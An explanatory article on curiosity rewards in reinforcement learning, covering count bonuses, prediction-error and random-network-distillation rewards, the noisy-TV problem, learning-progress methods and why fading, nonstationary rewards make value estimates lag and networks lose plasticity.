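# Fading and shifting curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning: detachment, derailment and moving targets

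## What is a curiosity reward, and why is it meant to fade?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The task usually provides this reward, for example when the agent scores points in a video game or reaches a goal. A curiosity reward is an extra reward that the agent's own learning system computes. It is high when the agent reaches something it has rarely encountered or cannot yet predict, and it falls as that thing becomes familiar. Many papers call it an "intrinsic reward" or "exploration bonus", and call the task reward "extrinsic reward".

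*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes a task reward as coming from a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. A curiosity reward does depend on that experience, so it is nonstationary, meaning that it changes during training for the same state and action. An agent may get a large reward the first time it enters a room and almost none the thousandth time. Designers make curiosity rewards nonstationary on purpose, although this causes most of the problems with them.

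### Some vocabulary

At each time step, the agent is in a state (its current situation, such as a position in a maze), takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward from the environment. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a game that ends when the agent loses its last life. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

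Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its worth; with γ = 0.999 it keeps about 74%. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s onward under its policy, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. The two obey the Bellman equation:

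Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. A distant reward can influence early decisions because the equation passes value backward from each state to the states that lead to it. When there are too many states to list, neural networks approximate the policy and the value function.

An on-policy algorithm learns only from experience its current policy has just gathered, then discards that experience. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), used in many of the curiosity experiments discussed below, is on-policy. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from older experience, which it typically keeps in a replay buffer, a large store of past steps (state, action, reward, next state) from which it draws training examples. Deep Q-networks (DQN), an early success on Atari games, use a replay buffer.

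Neural networks also suffer from catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, and each training step shifts those weights to fit the current examples. If examples of an old skill stop arriving, the network can lose that skill while learning something else. On-policy learners are especially vulnerable because a place disappears from their training data as soon as the policy stops visiting it. A replay buffer delays the forgetting for as long as it holds the old steps. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) treats forgetting as a central problem when an agent continues training, and Montezuma's Revenge is one of its test games.

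### When the task reward is too rare

The 1984 game Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example of a sparse task reward. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the player must collect keys to open doors. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that there can be hundreds of steps between rewards even under optimal play. An agent that learns only from the score can't learn anything until it first scores. The usual exploration method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. It will almost never find a rewarding sequence hundreds of steps long by chance.

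Reports differ on how badly agents play Montezuma's Revenge without a curiosity reward. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, wrote that most published agents averaged close to zero. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wrote that a random agent finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, and that several strong agents reliably reach about 2,500 points with no special exploration method. Their own PPO agent without a bonus averaged 2,497, against 4,753 for an average human. A score of 2,500 is therefore poor evidence that a curiosity reward works, and only gains beyond it count.

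Results also depend on the underlying agent. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same strong agent, Rainbow, which is descended from DQN. Every method scored higher than its inventors had reported, and the paper attributes most of the improvement to the better agent. An older count-based bonus reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, matching the newer ones.

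The common remedy is to add the two rewards:

total reward = task reward + η × curiosity reward

The factor η sets the weight of the curiosity reward. The agent now receives rewards it can learn from on the way to the first key. Novelty still has to be measured, and three methods dominate the literature.

### Counting visits

The oldest of the three comes out of statistics. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, considered environments with a finite list of states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has taken action a in state s a total of n times and has averaged the rewards. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from the true mean, states that with probability at least 1 − δ the true mean lies within

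√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed one. For δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.43 after 10 tries, 0.14 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000. Everything in the formula except n is constant, so the margin is some constant divided by √n.

The next step is optimism. The agent treats each action as if it were as good as the top of its margin allows. Either the action really is that good and the agent profits, or it is not, and the extra try narrows the margin. The agent is also uncertain about which state will follow, and Strehl and Littman fold both uncertainties into a single bonus inside the Bellman equation:

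Q(s,a) = average reward + γ × (expected value of the next state) + β/√n(s,a)

The resulting algorithm provably acts nearly optimally except on a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Later work often counts states alone, which gives the bonus β/√N(s).

The version of Strehl and Littman's algorithm that comes with a proof stops counting after m tries of each action in each state, so its bonus levels off at β/√m and never reaches zero. They capped the count mainly to make the analysis easier, because the value of a policy that keeps changing is hard to track. In their experiments, a very large or infinite m did better, ignoring computing time.

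Counting breaks down on a video game, where almost no screen ever recurs exactly and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues got around this with a density model, a model that assigns a probability to each screen on the evidence of the screens so far. Let p be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and p′ the probability just after. If the model behaved like a real tally with N sightings out of n, then p would equal N/n and p′ would equal (N+1)/(n+1). Solving these two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

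N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If one more sighting of a screen raises its probability from 1% to 1.98%, its pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. Seeing a similar screen also raises the count, even if the exact screen has never occurred.

In Bellemare and colleagues' Atari experiments, the bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 at a pseudo-count of zero, roughly 0.05 at one and 0.005 at a hundred, so it falls tenfold after a single sighting. A DQN-type agent with this bonus learned to get through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames.

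### Predicting what happens next

A second family of curiosity rewards is based on prediction instead of a tally. The agent trains a forward model, a network that predicts what comes next from the current state and action, and the model's error becomes the reward. Burda and colleagues cite work on this idea going back to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose title mentions both curiosity and boredom.

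The formula follows in a few lines, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, sketch. Let φ be a function that turns a raw observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features. The forward model gives a probability p for the features of the next state. The natural measure of surprise is −log p, which is near zero for an outcome that the model was sure of and large for one that it thought unlikely. Now let the model's distribution be a bell curve of fixed width σ around a single best guess f(s,a). Then

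−log p = ||f(s,a) − φ(s′)||² / 2σ² + a constant

Without the constant and the fixed scale, the curiosity reward is the squared distance ||f(s,a) − φ(s′)||².

Much depends on φ. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain why raw pixels are a bad choice with the example of leaves in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf, so an agent facing a tree would collect reward for ever from something that has no bearing on it. Their solution is to train φ on a different job: from the features of two successive states, a second network must work out which action the agent took in between. Leaves do not help with that, so the features have no reason to include them. (The features then change as they train, which adds a second source of drift to the reward; a fixed φ avoids this.)

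Trained on this reward alone, without points from the game, their agent crossed a significant portion of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The large-scale study ran the same kind of agent on 54 environments, again with no task reward. With features of Pathak's type, the agent scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, though in a few, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random. The study suggests the higher scores may be partly due to game designers laying out levels so that new sights and points tend to come together.

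### Imitating a random network

Random network distillation (RND) keeps the prediction error and drops the prediction of the future. Burda and colleagues set up two networks. The target network g gets random weights at the start and never trains. The predictor ĝ sees the same observation x and trains, on whatever the agent encounters, to reproduce the target's output. The curiosity reward is the predictor's remaining error:

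||ĝ(x) − g(x)||²

The target's outputs are meaningless, but the predictor's error still indicates how much experience it has had with similar inputs, because networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it. At least on digits, ordinary gradient training did not teach the predictor to copy the target everywhere, which would remove the reward for places the agent has never seen.

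The design removes some sources of prediction error unrelated to novelty. The target always gives the same output for a given observation, so randomness in the environment does not make that output unpredictable, and a predictor of suitable size can in principle represent the target. RND averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge after about two billion frames, more than three times the score of plain PPO and well above the average human score. On Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards, neither RND nor plain PPO found any positive reward.

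All three rewards are lifetime bonuses, which means they reflect everything the agent has seen since training began and do not reset between episodes. The count bonus falls on a known schedule. The other two fall as a network learns, and no simple formula gives the rate.

### Why the reward should run out

Part of the case for fading is in the definition. The reward pays for novelty, and a visit uses novelty up. In the words of the large-scale study, what is new "becomes old and boring with time". If the payment did not shrink, the agent could stay in the first interesting room and collect it indefinitely. Because it does shrink, the best-paying places are always the less familiar ones, and the agent has a reason to move on. Burda and colleagues describe the passing rewards as stepping-stones to nearby new states. (An agent can also leave a promising place before it has explored what lies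 beyond, the failure called detachment.)

Their RND agents that trained without any task reward show the effect. The best run found 21 rooms. The agents also earned points, since they had to take keys to open doors, and four out of five runs in the best setting reached a best return of 6,700. The returns did not stay high, because once handling the objects became repetitive, it no longer earned a curiosity reward and the agents had no reason to keep doing it.

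The curiosity reward should be gone by the end of training, while the task reward must remain. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) argue that adding a bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, which biases every value it learns relative to the original task. This bias does little harm if it is temporary, but if it persists, the final policy can be suboptimal.

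Suppose γ = 0.99, a treasure worth 1 ends the episode, and a spot next to it gives a curiosity reward of 0.02 per step. If that reward never shrank, staying there forever would be worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the treasure, so the optimal policy would never take the treasure. Taking it becomes the better choice once the curiosity reward drops below 0.01 per step. A count bonus with β = 0.05 falls to 0.01 after 25 visits.

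Something like the first half of this happens in practice. Once the RND agent had collected the task rewards it could get reliably, Burda and colleagues often saw it settle into jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such dangerous moments stay rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the novelty reward for them high.

A designer could also force the fade by shrinking η on a schedule, and Caron and colleagues' formula allows for that. But this lowers the reward everywhere at once, both in rooms the agent knows well and in rooms it has not found yet. Caron and colleagues want the fading to follow from learning, so they prefer information gain as the bonus, meaning the amount by which one more observation reduces the uncertainty of the agent's model of its environment. They prove that this bonus goes to zero as data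 accumulate, and that the values of the combined problem then converge to those of the original task. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics. The result holds in the limit of unlimited data, and the guaranteed rate of convergence slows as the number of state and action dimensions grows. The proof does not carry over to forward-model error in a noisy environment, because part of that error is due to chance and no amount of training removes it.

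## When does the reward fade too early, or not at all?

Ideally, the reward for a place would run out just as the agent finished learning about it. Neither count bonuses nor prediction-error rewards do this reliably. A count bonus shrinks with each visit, regardless of how much the agent has learned. A prediction-error reward can disappear for places the agent has never visited, or it can persist indefinitely.

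### How fast the reward falls

A bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. It halves each time the number of visits quadruples. The bonus never reaches zero, and the total over N visits keeps growing, at roughly 2√N. The first hundred visits give about 18.6 in total, and the next three hundred give about 20 more.

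The reward in this schedule doesn't depend on what the state contains. The agent still gets a reward of 0.1 on its hundredth visit to an empty corridor, long after it has learned all there is to learn there. It also gets 0.1 on its hundredth visit to a room full of moving machinery, even if it can't yet predict how any of the machinery moves.

In the simplest case, a learned predictor stores one number for a state, and each update moves that number a fraction α of the way to its target. Each update then multiplies the squared error, and so the reward, by (1 − α)². With α = 0.1, 12% of the original reward is left after ten updates and less than a billionth after a hundred. With α = 0.01, 82% is left after ten updates and 13% after a hundred. Engineers usually choose the learning rate α to keep training stable, but it also determines how long the curiosity reward lasts.

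Real predictors are neural networks that train on batches of examples, so how fast a state's reward fades also depends on its share of the data. If a state supplies one example in a thousand, each update moves the predictor only about a thousandth as far toward that state's target. At α = 0.1, 98% of the reward remains after a hundred such updates. This fits Burda and colleagues' explanation of why the RND agent kept jumping over a skull.

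A network too small to match its target everywhere never loses all of its error, so some reward remains permanently. The reward can also rise again, because training on new places may undo what the network learned about old ones, whereas a visit count never decreases.

### Fading before the first visit

Neural networks generalise to inputs that resemble their training data, so the curiosity reward for a state can fall before the agent has ever visited it.

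Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, encode each cell of a 30 × 30 grid as 60 numbers, 30 for the row and 30 for the column, all zero except a single 1 in each group. For any four cells that form the corners of a rectangle, the code for the top-left corner equals the code for the top-right plus the bottom-left minus the bottom-right. If predictor and target are both linear, a predictor that has learned three corners therefore has no error on the fourth, and the reward there is zero before the agent arrives. The networks in the paper are not linear, so they would not show the effect in this pure form. When Bhaskara and Wang ran RND on these cell codes, its error behaved much like a soft visit count.

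How much reward leaks away like this in a video game is harder to pin down. The handwritten-digit test of RND is mildly reassuring, because the predictor kept a large error on digits it had rarely seen. But two different digits look quite different, whereas a game screen with a key and the same screen without it differ by a handful of pixels. A predictor that has mastered one of those screens may have little error left on the other, although the key changes what the agent can do next. (In work on vision-language agents, which act on images and text, an early fade goes by the name "curiosity drain".)

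*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) aims to correct what it describes as an inconsistent bonus in RND. Its method samples the target's output from a normal distribution instead of keeping it fixed, which allows a quantitative analysis of how the reward converges if the target distributions of different states are independent. The paper notes that this assumption may fail in practice, because neural networks estimate the distributions and may produce similar ones for similar states.

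### Noise that keeps paying

The noisy TV is the standard example of a reward that never fades. Suppose the next observation is random and the forward model has learned its exact probabilities, so there is nothing left to learn. The reward −log p still averages out to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The average is 0.69 per toss for a fair coin, 6.9 per press for a television that jumps to one of 1,000 equally likely channels, and zero for a corridor whose next view is certain. An agent that maximizes this reward would therefore keep changing channels.

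In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in games, so they set up a test in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal, and only the goal gave a task reward. PPO without curiosity did not find the goal in any trial, while PPO with a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a TV to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the curiosity reward used random or learned features, though some agents still came to reach the goal consistently if the run was long enough. The study reports this as learning curves from one maze and gives no figure for the slowdown, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how severe it is.

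The reward can also fail to fade when the environment isn't random. Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, too limited a class of models, or an observation that hides part of the situation can leave errors that never go away. A reward computed from error does not distinguish these errors from noise.

RND's target is fixed, but its reward still stays high when the agent watches a TV that shows a new picture every time, because the predictor keeps receiving inputs it has never trained on.

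### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber proposed two curiosity rewards in 1991, and Bhaskara and Wang restate both. One is the familiar prediction error. The other pays for the drop in error that one training step brings:

reward = error before the update − error after the update

The errors before and after the update are both measured on the same transition (one step from a state, through an action, to the next state). Where the model can learn, the update reduces the error and the agent earns a reward. On a noisy TV, training doesn't help the model predict the next picture, so the reward should be near zero.

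The measurement is flawed because the update moves the model's prediction toward the same sample used to compute the second error, so the error on that sample usually falls even if the sample was pure noise. Bhaskara and Wang found that a single update could greatly reduce the error in any cell of their grid, learnable or not.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare the current error with an average instead. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains a second network on a queue of errors from the previous version of the forward model, so that it predicts the old model's expected error in a given situation. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. In front of a noisy TV, the old and new models predict equally badly, so the reward averages about zero. Hou and colleagues report that their agent explored more of a 3D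 maze than agents with competing bonuses and collected more task reward in Atari games, in tests that included noisy versions.

They also prove that, for Gaussian noise of constant size, the reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and, under a further condition on the model, is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proven bound does not guarantee that a larger reward means more information. They add that it is hard to say how far the theorems hold without the noise assumption.

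Rewards for progress can also fade too early. If the learning rate is too small or training reaches a plateau, the model stops improving in a part of the environment it could still learn, and the reward disappears.

### Curiosity-Critic against random exploration

Bhaskara and Wang start from a more ambitious quantity, the improvement that each update brings across every transition the agent has ever visited. Computing this directly would mean running the model over the whole history at every step. If later rewards count as much as early ones (γ close to 1), most of the sum cancels. Suppose the error on some transition goes from 9 to 8 to 7.5 to 7.1 over the course of training. The improvements are 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and they add up to 1.9, which is the first error minus the last. Each visit can therefore pay:

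reward = error now − error that will remain when training is over

Nobody knows the remaining error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. After each model update, the critic trains to predict the error that the model still makes on that transition. For pure noise, the estimate settles at the noise level and the reward drops to about zero. Schmidhuber's two schemes are special cases. Setting the estimate to zero gives his error reward, and setting it to the error after a single update gives his improvement reward. The estimate also includes any error that the model is too weak to remove, which in principle addresses Burda and colleagues' warning about limited models.

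The test environment was the 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 450 cells in the left half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the right half, a new coin flip set each pixel on every visit, so even the best possible prediction has an error of about 7.07. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and took 35,000 steps. Every method trained the same model and differed only in the reward, and there was no task reward. The score was the model's average error on the learnable left half.

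| Reward | Final error on the learnable half (five runs, ± standard deviation) | Share of the last 5,000 steps spent there |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| Schmidhuber, prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | about 0% |
| Schmidhuber, one-step improvement | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| Visit count, 1/√N | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| RND on the cell's row and column | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
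| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |

With the error reward, the agent had stopped visiting the learnable half by step 15,000, and its model ended up no better there than an untrained one. RND on the pixels failed in the same way. Rewarding one-step improvement did far better than rewarding error, but still worse on average than moving at random. With five runs and spreads of about 0.4, the gap between one-step improvement and random movement is suggestive at best.

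Curiosity-Critic beat random exploration in all five paired runs, by 21% on average. It brought the error below 3.0 in 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on rows and columns and 34,400 for one-step improvement. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the patterns. This supports the idea that it is easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to learn to predict it.

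Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that it would do much worse in a maze with obstacles. They argue that the visit count does poorly because it sends the agent to noisy and learnable cells alike, which dilutes the learning. This is less convincing, because the counting agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random agent did, yet its error was more than twice as high. Something besides the share of time must matter, perhaps the order of the visits or how much the model forgets between them. Bhaskara and Wang leave tests on Atari and other large environments to future work, so their results support the reward's design on little more than a toy problem.

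### Which rewards vanish when they should

Caron and colleagues tested their claim that information gain fades while prediction error need not. They used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must build up momentum to get out of a valley, and added random noise to the car's movement. In one version the noise was the same everywhere, and in the other it was greater at high speed and near the valley floor. An ensemble of forward models learned to predict the car's movement while it acted at random. Prediction error and the entropy of the ensemble's predictions levelled off above zero, while expected information gain went to zero in both versions.

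The bonus is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every model predicts a fair coin, both terms are 1 bit and the bonus is zero, even though the flip is random. If half the models are certain of heads and half of tails, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, the individual predictions have none, and the bonus is 1 bit. The bonus therefore rewards the agent where the models disagree, and more data can settle a disagreement.

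Caron and colleagues also give a formula for how fast the bonus is guaranteed to fade. Under their assumptions, the bonus after n observations shrinks like n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where d is the number of state and action dimensions and α, in this formula, measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α = 1 and constants left aside, ten thousand observations bring the bonus down to about 0.1 when d = 2, but only to about 0.4 when d = 8. These figures are not directly comparable with a count bonus, because n counts all observations and N counts only the visits to one state. Still, a bonus tied to learning should fade more slowly in a more complicated world, as it does here.

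The choice of bonus also affected how often the agent solved the task. An agent that planned ahead with its learned models and used information gain as its bonus solved Mountain Car within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs with uneven noise and 17 of 20 with even noise. With entropy as the bonus, the same agent solved it in 8 and 10 runs, respectively. A PPO agent that used information gain without planning could learn from the bonus only after receiving it, and it scored no better than a random agent in the even-noise version, even though that bonus fades properly.

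Even a reward that fades on time may not make an agent explore well. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work out what a perfect maximizer of each intrinsic reward would do with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent permanently chooses between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play doesn't reveal this, but the display keeps showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way, so by inspecting it gives up only the random display.

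An agent that maximizes the 1/√N bonus skips inspection whenever it plans over 64 or more steps. After inspection, almost every observation is the same blank, so its count climbs and the bonus shrinks. The running display spreads observations over more labels, which keeps each count lower. Over 10,000 steps, Viteri and colleagues bound the total bonus at no more than 202 for inspection and no less than 279 for play. The bonus for each observation fades as intended, but the agent still skips the only informative action. A reward for surprising observations leads to the same choice at every discount factor, for the same reason that it draws agents to a noisy TV.

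Information gain does better, because an agent that maximizes it inspects for every finite planning horizon and every discount factor below 1. The preference for inspecting disappears only when the agent sums rewards over an infinite future without discounting. Every policy then earns the same 2 bits, because an agent that waits long enough becomes almost certain about the alarm anyway. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each some initial probability, total information gain is always higher for a policy that learns strictly more.

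That guarantee does not extend to every reward for learning. Some rewards measure how far the agent's beliefs move at each update, and two of these are larger for learning three facts in stages than for learning four at once. Schmidhuber's later idea, compression progress, rewards the agent for finding a shorter description of its past experience. It can fail on a machine with two buttons, where one reveals an unknown fact about the world, the other gives a meaningless coin flip, and either answer then repeats for ever. The two records look alike, so a compressor that does not know which button is which makes equal progress on both, and in at least one of the two possible wirings an optimal agent presses the useless button. Viteri and colleagues leave open what happens if the compressor knows the possible worlds in advance.

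All of these results describe the policy that would earn the most reward. Viteri and colleagues set aside whether training would find that policy, and a reward that shrinks while the agent is still learning from it makes the policy harder to find.

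## Why is a fading reward hard to learn from?

The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for an action in a given state stays the same, but a curiosity reward is designed to change. The theory models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, under fixed rules. If there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1, some fixed policy does at least as well as every other, including policies that use the whole past. The Bellman equation for the best achievable values then has a single solution, and repeated updates bring any starting guess closer to it.

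### The part of the state that the policy cannot see

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, write the curiosity reward as B(s, a, s′ | φ), where φ stands for the quantities that set the reward's size. For a count bonus, φ is the table of counts, and for RND it is the predictor's weights. If the features are still training, φ also includes their weights. The agent's steps change φ because each visit raises a count or gives the predictor another example.

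If the policy received both the state and φ as input, the reward would again follow a fixed rule and the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process. But the policy normally receives only the state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the agent observes only part of what determines the outcome. A POMDP is not guaranteed to have an optimal fixed policy that depends only on the current observation, because the best policy may need memory.

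Creus Castanyer and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 on odd steps, another gives 1 on even steps, and the agent can't tell which step it is on. Any fixed rule for choosing a button, including a coin toss, averages 0.5 per step. Alternating correctly would give 1 on every step, but the agent would need to know whether the step is odd or even.

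Count-based rewards behave similarly. Suppose an agent makes 100 visits to two rooms, each of which gives a reward of 1/√N on its Nth visit. The agent collects about 18.6 in total if it always picks the same room and about 25.5 if it alternates. A coin toss does almost as well as alternating, so in this case the agent loses little by not knowing the visit counts. It loses far more at a junction with ten side passages, seven of which it has already exhausted. The junction looks the same as it did at the start of training, so a fixed policy cannot switch to the three fresh passages. Only further training can change the policy, and that is much slower than using a memory of past visits. Many RND runs also use many copies of the agent that share one predictor, so the reward for a room can fall before a particular copy has ever entered it.

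Dropping the discount factor does not restore a best policy either. Viteri and colleagues show that with a 1/√N-type bonus on their alarm machine, every policy earns infinite total reward and zero average reward per step, so all policies tie on both measures.

None of this proves that agents fail in practice. Deep networks have few guarantees even when the reward is fixed, and PPO with an RND bonus clearly learns something. Strehl and Littman's counting agent keeps its guarantee because it has a model of the environment and can use it to recompute its values as the counts change. Most deep agents have no such model and can only adjust their old values gradually.

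There is some direct evidence that the hidden counts matter. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents on the same count bonus with and without the counts in the policy's input. In a maze where the only task reward lay 75 coordinated actions away, PPO and A2C (another on-policy algorithm) came close to the best possible return only when they could see the counts. The same was true of PPO with a recurrent memory, which could in principle have learned to keep count. However, the counts also record where the agent has been, which may help in a maze whether or not the reward drifts. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the counts hurts performance, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by the drift.

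### Old rewards in the value estimates

Suppose an agent keeps an estimate V of what a room pays, starting at 1. After each visit it moves V a tenth of the way toward the bonus it has just received:

V ← V + 0.1 × (1/√N − V)

| Visit | Bonus received | Estimate after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

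At the tenth visit the estimate is twice the bonus, so the agent returns expecting twice the reward it will get. If a second room always gives 0.5, the agent would do better to switch after four visits, because the fifth gives only 0.45. If it follows its estimate, it stays for fifteen, because V is still 0.52 after the fourteenth visit and only drops to 0.49 after the fifteenth. The eleven extra visits give a total reward of about 3.6, compared with 5.5 in the second room. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but it would also make the estimate fluctuate more when rewards are noisy.

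The lag grows with distance from the reward. Suppose an empty corridor leads to the room, and the agent updates the corridor's value toward its current estimate for the room, at the same rate and also starting from 1. After ten trips, the corridor's value is still about 0.89 (ignoring discounting), although the room's reward has fallen to 0.32. The agent decides whether to go to the room when it reaches the mouth of the corridor, so its choice depends on the corridor's value. Methods that pass rewards back over several steps at once, as PPO usually does, reduce this extra lag.

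Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, argue that adding a curiosity reward to the task reward gives the Q-function a moving target, which increases the data needed to learn it. This is especially wasteful when the task reward is constant, because a Q-function for the task reward alone would have been easier to learn. They also argue that the bonus for reaching a new area persists in the Q-function, so agents explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

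The oscillation arises when the agent can choose between two fading rooms and the room that pays 0.5. It enters the fading room with the higher estimate, and the visit lowers that estimate. The other fading room now has the higher estimate, so the agent goes there, lowers that estimate too, and returns to the first. It makes thirty visits before both estimates are below 0.5.

A designer cannot undo this by turning the curiosity reward down. Morere and Ramos point out that a change in its weight affects only future rewards. If the designer set the weight to zero after the tenth visit, the estimate of 0.64 would still be 0.22 after ten more visits. If the agent never went back, an estimate stored in a table would stay at 0.64 indefinitely. (Their own proposal keeps separate values for the task and for exploration.)

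Off-policy agents have another source of stale rewards, because a replay buffer may store each bonus at its value when the visit happened. The ten bonuses in the table's example average 0.50, while the current bonus is 0.32. For a 1/√N bonus, the average of all past bonuses is about twice the current one after many visits. Even a network that fitted such a buffer perfectly would overestimate the room's value, unless the algorithm recomputed each bonus when it drew the step from the buffer.

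A fading reward causes larger errors in an agent's value estimates when the discount factor γ is high. Suppose the agent can stay in one spot that gives a reward of 1 per step, and that this reward then falls by 0.001 with each update. After 300 updates the reward is 0.7. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward of 0.7 would be worth 70, but the agent's estimate is about 79.5 because it still includes older, higher rewards. If the agent makes one update per step, the true value is only about 60, because the reward will keep falling while the Bellman update treats the current reward as permanent. With γ = 0.9, the constant reward would be worth 7.0, the estimate is 7.1 and the true value is 6.9, so the error is much smaller. However, an agent needs a long planning horizon, and so a high γ, to value distant frontiers.

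### How a slow fade pulls the policy off the task

A curiosity reward can distort behaviour even if the agent's estimates are up to date. In the earlier example of the treasure next to a spot that pays a curiosity reward, a count bonus of β/√N with β = 0.05 distracts the agent for 25 visits. The number of visits grows with the square of β, so it is 2,500 for β = 0.5 and 10,000 for β = 1.

If the agent judges the spot by an estimate that lags as in the table, it makes about 40 visits instead of 25. The bias that Caron and colleagues warn of disappears once the bonus has faded, but if the training budget runs out before then, the agent is left with a policy for the combined reward instead of the task reward.

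### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Stale values disappear with enough further training, at least in principle. But training on changing targets can also damage the network itself, so that after long training it fits new data less well than a fresh network of the same design would. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses a skill it had already learned.

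Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit Igl and colleagues (2020) and Dohare and colleagues with showing plasticity loss in on-policy agents. Dohare and colleagues' *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* appeared in Nature in 2024. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) lists several reinforcement learning tasks in which plasticity loss harms performance. It distinguishes two forms, in which a network either cannot reduce its training error after the data change, or reduces that error but generalises badly to inputs it has not seen.

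Two mechanisms that slow or stop a network's learning come up repeatedly. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. If a unit's input becomes negative for all the data, the unit outputs only zero, receives no gradient, and stops learning. Weights also tend to grow during training, and a step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less, so the network effectively learns more slowly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the data change because the policy changes, and the targets change because the agent computes them from its own estimates. According to the theoretical analysis in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), these changes shrink the gradients and leave the network less able to adjust its outputs for different inputs independently. A fading curiosity reward makes the targets change even more.

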